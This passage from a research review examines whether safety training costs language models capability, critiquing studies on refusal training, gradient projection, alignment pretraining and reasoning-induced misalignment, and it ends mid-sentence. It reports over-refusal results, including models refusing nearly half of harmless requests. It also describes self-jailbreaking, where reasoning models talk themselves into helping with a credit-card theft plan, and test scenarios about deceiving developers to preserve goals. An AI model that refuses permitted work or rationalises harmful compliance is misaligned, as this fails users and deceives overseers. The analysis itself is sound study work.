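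However, the near-zero result is weaker evidence than it seems. Average accuracy ranges only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English. A score of about 86% on 500 questions has a sampling error of around 1.6 percentage points, so after both subtractions much of the remaining variation could be noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. Accuracy also doesn't fully explain the differences between languages, since adding language averages to a regression that already included accuracy and model averages improved its predictions of both safety measures. Choi and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the language or the country, because they tested only one country per language.

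More importantly, a model tested in French has the same weights and safety training as when it is tested in Korean. Model fixed effects therefore remove the amount of safety training along with the confounders. The study is a good way to find out whether a model is less safe in languages where it is less competent, but it can't estimate the safety tax, however many languages it includes.

In the same data, the two safety measures were correlated across the ten models, and those that resisted attacks better also tended to notice more cultural mistakes (r = −0.74 between attack success and cultural sensitivity). Among the seven models whose weights aren't public, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be chance. Across countries within a single model, it was −0.63 for Grok 4.20 but +0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

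### Moves inside model families

Developers often release a family of models under one name, in different sizes or successive versions. Comparing models within a family holds the developer constant, and probably some of the training recipe.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for advice from people whose options are limited in ways they don't mention. In one scenario, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses this might tell her to apply for an emergency visa. Another language model graded each reply from 1 to 5 on several scales. The "capability" scale measures whether the person could follow the advice, which is narrower than the usual meaning of capability. On the harm scale, a higher number means safer advice.

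Across the 15 models, the two scales have a correlation of +0.92. A line through the models' scores rises by 0.47 points of safety for each point of capability. This table compares moves inside families with what that line would predict:

| Move | Change in capability | Predicted change in safety | Actual change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | +0.33 | −0.09 |
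| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.29 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.67 | +0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.09 |

Safety rose less than the line predicts in every move, and it did not rise at all in the Claude move. The Claude score fell by 0.09, which on a five-point scale is better described as no change than as a loss. For the GPT models, most of the improvement was in the score for physical harm, such as advice that could get someone injured or arrested. That score rose by 0.75, while the score for social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer, rose by only 0.23.

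Part of the gap between prediction and outcome comes from using a straight line. Four very weak models score low on both scales and make the line steep. Without them, the correlation falls to +0.65 and the slope to 0.23. The safety changes in the Claude and Gemini families are still below what this flatter line predicts, but the change with the move to GPT-6.1 Sol is above it. The table is therefore good evidence that the correlation across all 15 models is a poor guide to what happened in particular families, but much weaker evidence that safety generally lags behind capability. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is one of the models in the table, also graded almost everything. Another grader, from OpenAI, agreed closely with it on a subset of the replies.

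In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models within two families over a much wider range of sizes. They sent 1,128 harmful requests to 19 models that write out their reasoning, and graded both the reasoning and the answers. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, the overall safety score rose with each increase in model size, from 33.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.4 at 671 billion.

In the Qwen3 series, safety also rose with size at first. The safety score was 37.1 at 0.6 billion parameters, 64.6 at 4 billion and 76.4 at 30 billion. But the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, scored only 54.0, about the same as the one with 1.7 billion. The rank correlation between size and safety is 0.89 for the seven smallest models and 0.43 for all eight. A single correlation or within-group slope would not show that safety rose with size and then fell.

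Gao and colleagues blame the fall on an "always-help" tendency in very capable models, which find innocent interpretations for harmful requests. Some of their measurements fit this explanation. The largest Qwen3 model recognised harmful intent less often than the mid-sized ones, and its answers were more practical to carry out. But one model is weak evidence for a claim about scale, and DeepSeek's far larger model shows no such fall. Gao and colleagues' overall score is also a slightly odd mixture of ten measures, one of which scores longer and more complex responses higher.

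Models in the same family can differ in more than size. The six smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 series are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the big model's outputs, not smaller versions of it. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that a model with 35 billion parameters scored about 12 percentage points lower on safety than one with 27 billion. But the 35-billion model uses only about 3.5 billion of its parameters at a time, while the other uses all of them. This makes it hard to say which model is bigger, or whether size caused the difference in safety.

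Gao and colleagues make one comparison that avoids this problem. Users can switch the Qwen3 models' written reasoning on or off, so researchers can test the same weights both ways, and any difference must come from the setting. Turning reasoning on made answers riskier in the smallest model, safer in the mid-sized models, and riskier in the largest, so the effect had no consistent direction even within one family.

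### What changes between versions

A new version of a model usually has more compute, newer data, different training methods and different safety work at the same time. In the notation above, nearly all the differences of interest are in z_ij. This is why Rohrer and Murayama say that data on changes within a unit are not sufficient for a causal conclusion. Their example is a person who is both more talkative and happier on some days than others, which may be because those are the days with parties. Comparing the person with themselves controls for their personality but not for whether they went to a party that day.

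A fixed-effects analysis can also adjust for differences between versions of a model if the researcher knows how much compute, data and safety training went into each one. Developers rarely publish this information, and if several of these factors always increase together, the researcher couldn't separate their effects even with complete records.

It is also unclear what "the effect of capability on safety" means. Rohrer and Murayama discuss a similar problem with asking whether obesity shortens life. A person can lose weight through diet, through exercise or by losing a limb, and nobody would expect all three to have the same effect on life expectancy. Some statisticians conclude that the effect of weight as such isn't well defined, while others think it exists but is hard to isolate.

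Capability has the same problem. A developer can raise it with a larger model, better data, more reasoning practice or access to software tools. Each could affect safety differently, and an average over past releases combines their effects in whatever proportions developers happened to use. A narrower question, such as how doubling a model's reasoning training affects its resistance to jailbreaks, is much more likely to have a clear answer.

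Data from within a unit aren't necessary either. Suppose a laboratory trains 200 small models and chooses 100 of them at random for extra safety training. It tests each model's capability once, at the end. Write Y(1) for the capability a model would have with the extra training and Y(0) for what it would have without. Nobody can observe both for the same model. But because the choice was random, the two groups would have had the same capability on average if they had been treated alike, and so

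average of Y(1) − Y(0) = average capability with extra training − average capability without it,

apart from chance differences between the groups. This compares different models, just as a cross-model correlation does, and yet it estimates the average safety tax. It works because the laboratory decided which models got the training. In a set of released models, the developers decided, for reasons that also affected everything else about the model.

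## Experiments that add safety training to one model

Few laboratories can afford to train 200 models to answer one question, so most researchers give safety training to a single finished model and compare its scores before and after. The developer, architecture and original training stay the same, which removes most of the confounders in comparisons across released models. The main remaining problem is that further training can change a model in ways unrelated to safety.

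### What a sound ablation needs

Any further training can erode a model's existing skills. A model that trains for a long time on cooking recipes may get worse at mathematics, because the training changes weights it also uses for algebra. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. To separate forgetting from effects specific to safety training, an experiment needs a control arm, which is a second copy of the same starting model that gets the same amount of training on neutral data.

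Write J₀ for the capability score of the starting model, J_s for its score after safety training and J_n for its score after neutral training. Then

J₀ − J_s = (J₀ − J_n) + (J_n − J_s).

The first bracket is the loss from further training of any kind, and the second is the loss from the safety content. Suppose the model scores 70 before further training, 64 after neutral training and 61 after safety training. The total loss is 9 points, of which the safety content accounts for 3. A developer who adds a separate training stage for safety loses all 9 points, while one who can mix the safety data into a stage that would happen anyway loses about 3.

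*Who Pays More for Safety?* includes a small controlled experiment. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also got 20,000 safety examples, while the control got 20,000 more ordinary instructions. The safety examples were in English and the additional ordinary instructions were in six languages, so the two copies' training differed in language as well as safety content.

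Experiments also need repeated runs, because two runs of the same training never give exactly the same model. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the average scores of two arms with n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ at 2 points and one run per arm, training that has no effect would appear to raise or lower the score by 3 points or more about 29% of the time. With five runs per arm, this would happen about 2% of the time.

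Finally, researchers should test several amounts of safety training, because an extreme amount may reduce capability when a moderate amount would not. They can then also compare two methods at the same level of safety, which is fairer than comparing them at the same number of training examples.

None of the studies below meets all of these requirements in its main experiments.

### What the safety tax leaves out

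The safety tax is the before-and-after difference, J₀ − J_s. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a slightly different definition that counts any gain in reasoning as a tax of zero:

T = max(J₀ − J_s, 0).

Setting T to zero when safety training doesn't reduce capability matches the everyday idea of a tax, but it biases averages upwards. If safety training has no effect and the measured difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, T averages about 0.8 points.

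Neither definition accounts for how much safer the model became, how much computing power the training used, or what neutral training would have done. The most serious omission is *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, because of the word "kill". Capability exams contain few questions like this, so a model could keep its full score in mathematics while refusing half of all harmless questions about medicines or locks. Researchers have to test for over-refusal separately, and many of them don't do so.

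People were measuring these losses before reasoning models existed. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. Much of the early work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of the losses from this training, and found them in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, was the best of the remedies they tried.

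The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Later experiments give good reason to doubt that word.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) popularised the term with an experiment on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers took three such models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen model, and trained each on 1,000 safety examples for five rounds.

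The safety training used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain gives long reasoning before the answer. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Training | GPQA | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
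| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| | SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| | SafeChain | 54.6 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| | SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer and much worse at science. On s1.1-32B, the average over GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 that the original Qwen model scored before reasoning training.

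These large losses are unlikely to be all noise, but it is less clear that safety caused them. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's science score by 8 points without making the model any safer, so that loss looks more like damage from further training than an effect of added safety. DirectRefusal may also teach a model to think briefly about everything, which would hurt it on hard problems even if the training examples had nothing to do with harm. The main experiments don't include a control trained on neutral questions with short reasoning, which could have tested this. Huang and colleagues measured only reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, not over-refusal.

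Xie and colleagues later trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal too, with similar settings. The drop on GPQA was almost the same, from 60.1 to 35.4. But on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, their model's score fell 18 points, from 92.6 to 74.4, while Huang and colleagues had seen a fall of 43 points, from 91.6 to 48.8. The gap could come from chance in training or from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

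### Rewording the safety data

SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's science score by only 1 point. The SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues guessed that training does less damage when the training text resembles what the model would write itself.

Xie and colleagues turned this guess into a method:

1. Ask the model to put the reasoning and the answer of each safety example into its own words.
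2. Throw out rewrites that ramble past 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and use the original text in those cases.
3. Train the model on the result.

They tested it on s1.1-7B, a smaller model that started with a reasoning average of 57.8 and a safety average of 38.3.

| Safety data | Wording | Reasoning | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
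| | Reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| | Reworded | 42.3 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| | Reworded | 44.1 | 98.1 |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison because the average safety scores are identical with and without rewording. Rewording reduced the loss in reasoning from 36.7 points to 15.5. This supports the idea that much of the loss comes from unfamiliar text, although rewording helped much less with STAR-1.

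The study also varied the number of original DirectRefusal examples. As it grew from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. A second experiment kept the total at 600 examples but varied how many were reworded. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all of them reworded. The 16.4% and 29.0% both seem to come from training on 600 original examples, so two runs of the same setup may differ by more than 12 points. Variation of that size is too small to explain the trend, but it could explain smaller differences in the study.

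Training on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's safety average from 38.3 to 89.3, but it caused nearly as much over-refusal as training on 1,000. Before training, the model answered every harmless question in XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests that look dangerous. It answered 51.8% of them after ten examples and 49.8% after 1,000.

Over-refusal depended heavily on what the training examples contained. After training on all 959 R1-ACT examples, which teach the model to judge whether a request is harmful, the model still answered 81.2% of the harmless questions. After training on ten examples, all harmful requests, it answered only 43.8%. These rates appear to be for the original wording, so they don't show whether rewording reduces over-refusal.

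Another experiment trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. Training on reworded data made the model much safer with no measured loss of reasoning. Safety rose to 98.7, and reasoning was 59.2, slightly higher than before training. The matching run with the original wording didn't change the safety average, so this pair isn't a good test of rewording.

### Keeping safety updates away from general skills

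Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Several methods identify the part of each step that would damage general abilities and remove that part.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. The researchers run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and record the inputs, K, that reach each layer. If training changes the weights by Δ, the layer's output on these examples becomes

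(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK.

The output stays the same if ΔK = 0, so the method keeps only the part of each update that meets this condition.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and general text uses only the first. The method would change an update of (−0.3, +0.5) to the two weights into (0, +0.5). The model can still learn about safety through the second weight, and the layer's output for general text stays the same. Real text uses nearly every direction a little, so the method treats directions that the general examples barely use as unused. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only text like the 1,000 examples.

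The results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include a comparison with W-DOOR, an earlier method. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, and GSM8K and MATH are math tests.

| Version | HarmBench success rate | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 13.83% | 81.65 | 74.80 |
| W-DOOR | 0.51% | 57.85 | 37.15 |
| Null-space method | 0.50% | 81.96 | 75.05 |

The two methods reached the same level of safety on HarmBench, but W-DOOR halved the MATH score and the null-space method didn't reduce it. W-DOOR did slightly better on some other safety tests. On a second model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, the null-space method lowered most capability scores by less than a point, but it lowered instruction following by about 3 points.

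The method still involves a tradeoff. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, capability improved but safety got worse, because protecting performance on more kinds of text leaves fewer directions in which safety training can change the model.

The paper reports standard deviations from three runs, which is better than most of this literature. But it also reports them for the original models, which the researchers didn't train, so at least some of that variation comes from repeated testing rather than repeated training. None of the 14 main tests measures over-refusal.

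Sun, Zhang and colleagues, whose average results appeared earlier, protect abilities by looking at gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would affect a score fastest. They calculate gradients on small sets of examples about helpfulness and truthfulness, and remove those directions from the safety gradient g:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. The researchers recalculate them every few steps because the directions shift as the model changes. Between 100 and 200 examples per direction were enough.

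The individual scores are more mixed than the average. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, standard safety training lowered an instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9, while the projection kept it at 64.0. But the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell from 73.5 to 72.1 with standard training and to 70.6 with the projection. The projection seems to protect the abilities that researchers choose to protect, but others can still decline. It also lengthened one stage of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, which capability scores don't measure. The main results count XSTest as a safety test and don't report over-refusal separately.

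SAVeR², the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues, corrects a safety update only if it conflicts with reasoning. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), SAVeR² changes a safety gradient of (−3, 4), which points partly against it, to (0, 4). It leaves a safety gradient of (3, 4) unchanged because that update would help reasoning. The projection that Sun, Zhang and colleagues use would change both safety gradients to (0, 4).

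The training also rewards the model for four things that another language model can check:

- its reasoning considers whether the request is safe
- neither its reasoning nor its answer contains harmful material
- the reasoning and the answer agree
- the answer offers something useful, even when it is a refusal

At the same time, the model practises mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average capability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Capability rose slightly in the 1.5-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models. The claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is a bit strong, since the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

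The over-refusal results weaken that claim much more. The study tested three sets of harmless requests:

| Version | Safety | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 51.7 | 4.7% |
| SAVeR² | 99.0 | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with extra training on harmless requests | 96.1 | 22.3% |

The model in the second row has the same safety scores as the one that kept nearly all of its capability, so they are evidently the same version. Safety training lowered its capability scores by less than a point but made it refuse almost half of these harmless requests. Extra training cut that refusal rate by more than half and lowered safety by about 3 points, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it did before safety training.

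### The price depends on the model and the method

A model may lose some capability when a method brings it to a given safety level. The unavoidable loss at that level is the smallest loss that any possible method would cause, including methods that nobody has invented. Each experiment tests one method, so the loss it measures is an upper bound on the unavoidable loss.

The bound can be very loose. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, W-DOOR achieved near-perfect safety on HarmBench but lowered the MATH score by 38 points, while the null-space method achieved similar safety with almost no loss. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, W-DOOR lowered the MATH score by only 7 points, although that model started with a much lower score. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, SafeChain lowered the science scores of three closely related models by 1, 7 and 8 points. An estimate of the safety tax is therefore incomplete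 without both the model and the method.

A measured loss is an upper bound only for the abilities that the researchers tested, so it can also understate the full loss. For example, the capability scores for SAVeR² put almost no limit on how much over-refusal increased, and the increase was large.

Extra capability training causes a similar problem. Suppose mathematics and code practice alone would have raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 65.5 to 68. Its final score of 64.8 would then mean safety training lowered the score by 3.2 points, not 0.7. *SAVeR²* uses the right comparison in its theory, where it defines the tax of each training step relative to a step of reasoning practice alone. But its main results compare the finished model with the starting one, so they can't rule out such a hidden loss.

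Even so, the evidence generally shows that the largest losses come from simple methods that train a model on refusals from another source and do nothing to protect its other skills. Researchers have repeatedly reduced those losses without giving up much safety, so the early losses were probably much larger than necessary.

### Changing the original training data

Developers can also try to make a model safer by changing the text used in its main training run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines may learn that AI assistants act this way.

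The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents, and added other text to keep the total the same. They trained a third on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well, which made up about 1% of its training data.

To measure safety, the researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good option and one bad one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option when tested right after the main training run. The capability score is each model's average on seven tests, which were run after all the models had received the same further training in conversation and safety.

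| Training data | Bad option chosen | Average capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 0.49 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 0.48 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 0.45 |

The good behaviour extended to scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover, where the rate of bad behaviour fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after the later safety training.

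The researchers got a similar benefit by adding the documents only in the last 1% of the main training. After the later stages, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout. Its average capability was 0.47.

Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal, which is reasonable for the averages, but scores on some tests fell more. Adding the documents throughout training lowered the score on a test of easy science questions from 0.85 to 0.74, and adding them late lowered the MMLU score from 0.53 to 0.47.

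It is also hard to say how much of the loss comes from safety training. Each version took around 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so there was only one run of each, and the variation in scores between runs is unknown. A version trained on a similar number of synthetic documents about badly behaved AI could serve as a control. If its capability fell by the same amount, the likely cause would be synthetic text in general, but the main capability table omits this version. None of the seven tests measures over-refusal.

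Filtering can also target dangerous knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, as evidence that rigorous filtering can keep a model from learning chosen technical topics. The drop from 0.49 to 0.48 is weak evidence of how much this kind of filtering would reduce capability, because removing stories about AI is very different from removing parts of biology or chemistry.

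### Costs in different languages

How much safety reduces capability may also depend on who is using the model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* examines this in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai by comparing four released models with altered copies that refuse far less.

Both versions answered harmless requests that look dangerous, 300 in each language, and another language model judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the altered copy, so 50% means no overall preference. This measures over-refusal directly and also detects vague or incomplete answers that a count of refusals would miss.

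| Model | Cost in English | Average difference in the other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points |

The abstract of *Who Pays More for Safety?* states that people who use other languages "consistently" bear a higher cost, but this is true of only two of the four models. Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference on average, and Qwen3 shows the reverse.

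The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. Their figures are below 50% in every language, so the judge usually found the safety-trained model more helpful. One reason may be that altering the copies damaged them slightly. Gemma-3's copy, for example, averaged 62.2 on ordinary multilingual tests, compared with 66.0 for the original. The differences between languages are more trustworthy than the figures themselves, because the damage was fairly similar in each language.

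For Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, those differences largely remained when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, shrinking to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On ordinary requests that don't look dangerous, they fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and roughly zero for Qwen2.5, which suggests that most of the gap comes from safety training. On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma-3 refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese. On the easier sets, outright refusals explain less of the gap. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it was more practical or more comprehensive.

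The researchers attribute Qwen3's smaller capability loss outside English to safety training not taking effect properly in other languages. Their data only weakly support this. On a test of harmful requests, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% of the time in the other languages. The rate was highest in Korean, but it was lower in Chinese than in English.

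The small experiment with a control arm showed the same pattern in the Qwen3 family. The judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English and 41.6% of the time in four other languages. The researchers left out Korean because the small models often wrote garbled Korean. The English figure is a more direct sign of a tradeoff than the ones in the table, since neither copy had been altered after training. But it comes from one run of each copy. The safety examples were also all in English, so a developer who used examples in many languages could get a different result.

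## Experiments that add reasoning training or compress a model

Researchers can also run the reverse experiment, changing a model's capability and testing whether it is still safe. The result need not mirror the safety tax.

Developers often train finished models on worked solutions to hard problems, which should make the models reason better. They also often store models' weights at lower precision, which saves memory and usually makes the models slightly worse.

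### Ten thousand harmless examples

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 examples of long written reasoning. The models already refused most harmful requests before this training. The examples contained nothing harmful, and a little over half were about mathematics, with most of the rest about code or general problems.

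The researchers then sent each model 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. They also measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam. They tested reasoning with GPQA and two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The "penalty" rows show results for a repair method described below.

| Model | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
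| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, original | 10.0% | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B, reasoning training | 20.3% | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3B, reasoning training with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B, reasoning training | 25.3% | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B, reasoning training with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

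Reasoning training roughly doubled the share of harmful answers at both model sizes but hardly improved reasoning. The clearest gain was for the 3-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, which solved about one more problem out of 30. Because the models gained so little capability, they are a poor example of trading safety for capability.

The same thing didn't happen in the researchers' other five runs:

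| Model and training data | Harmful answers, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B, first run | 7.0% → 6.3% | 38.4 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second run | 7.0% → 4.7% | 38.4 → 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, control data | 10.0% → 12.7% | 29.7 → 24.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% → 5.0% | 28.8 → 28.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0% → 30.7% | 41.5 → 19.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter model had the largest GPQA gains in the study and gave harmful answers slightly less often, though its AIME scores were mixed. Ministral's training seems to have simply damaged it. The runs used different settings, and some used more than twice as many examples as others, so they don't show that model size or family caused the differences in results.

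The control data were 10,000 ordinary step-by-step mathematics solutions. Training on them raised the number of harmful answers only from 30 to 38 out of 300, so further training alone probably doesn't explain the doubling. But the two sets of examples differ in subject, source and format, and the control can't show which difference matters.

### Repairing the damage

Zhu and colleagues' repair works on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took 520 harmful requests and recorded the original model's activations after a refusal and after a compliant answer. The average difference between the two gives a "safety direction", Ŝ, in each layer. During reasoning training, they measured how far each layer had moved along it:

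d = (h_trained − h_original) · Ŝ,

where h is the layer's activations. They then added half the average of d² to the quantity that training tries to minimise. The model could still change in other directions, but moving along Ŝ now carried a penalty.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising five layers was enough to restore safety. In the smaller model, penalising seven layers stopped the movement in those layers but not in later ones, and safety didn't recover until the researchers penalised 14.

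Harmful answers then fell to the original rate or below. The best comparison for judging the penalty's effect on capability is the same reasoning training without the penalty. With the penalty, GPQA scores were 2.7 points lower for the smaller model and 4.4 points lower for the larger, while AIME scores fell for one and rose for the other. Because there was only one training run of each kind, the true effect could be no loss or a loss of several points.

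The repaired models also reason only about as well as the originals, so the penalty may have partly undone the effect of the training. The penalty made the 7-billion-parameter model less likely to write out long reasoning, and most of the harm had been in responses with long reasoning. The main results don't report over-refusal.

### Reasoning-tuned models

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched off and on, as Gao and colleagues had done.

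| Parameters | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Here the bigger models are generally safer, but each model is less safe with reasoning turned on, a setting that usually helps with hard problems.

The effect of reasoning within a single model is not settled, though. The increase for the largest model could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Gao and colleagues used different requests and a different scoring system, and found that reasoning made the mid-sized models safer.

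Latif and colleagues also studied OLMo 3, a family whose developers publish models from each stage of training. Two branches start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, and one of them specialises in long reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished ordinary model 3.9%, and the finished reasoning model 7.6%. The two branches also differ in training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be why the reasoning model gave more unsafe answers than the ordinary one.

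Other OLMo versions received only reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% after training on following instructions to 55.7% after training on general tasks. The unsafe rate seems to have depended heavily on what the training rewarded.

The study's repair experiment used VibeThinker-3B, a small model with strong mathematical skills. It repeated these steps:

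1. Make 30 copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights.
2. Score the copies' replies to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, rewarding refusals of the harmful ones and useful answers to the harmless ones.
3. Move the model's weights towards the copies that scored best, and pull them back slightly towards their starting values.

During training, the researchers added an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They removed it for the final test, which had 200 harmful requests and eight replies to each.

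| Version | Unsafe replies | Mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| After repair | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Same method without the pull back | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The Qwen2.5 model that VibeThinker was built on gave unsafe replies 10.5% of the time, so the repair removed all of the measured difference between the two models. The repair lowered the mathematics score by one problem in 200. The last row is not a fair comparison of methods because that run used different training requests and a different amount of training.

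This result is promising, but it comes from one training run. The same Claude model graded the replies in training and in the test, and the researchers had already tried earlier versions on the test requests. They didn't test over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

### How much depends on the training method

Adding safety data to the reasoning training may take less work than repairing the model later. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were built from. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the reasoning models complied with 60% to 95%.

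When asked to classify the same requests, the reasoning models could still correctly identify them as unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. But when responding to the requests, they often produced a justification for helping and then complied. For example, one model, asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences.

Yong and Bach then retrained one of these models, s1.1-7B, from its original Qwen model, adding as few as 50 safety examples to its 1,000 reasoning examples. The new version refused over 95% of harmful requests, with no measured loss on science and mathematics tests.

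The safety examples came from STAR-1. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1 after its reasoning training had finished, its average reasoning score fell by 17 points. The difference between the two experiments is large, given that they used the same model and the same source of safety data. But they used different tests and may have used very different numbers of safety examples, so the timing of the safety training may not explain the whole difference.

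The effect on safety may also depend on the kind of reasoning training. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 points on average. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it by 3 points.

Their theory explains when this second kind of training should leave safety alone. Suppose a model has several patterns of response to a request. Pattern r succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). Training makes successful patterns more common by giving each one a weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. Average safety then changes from E[s] to E[sw]/E[w], so

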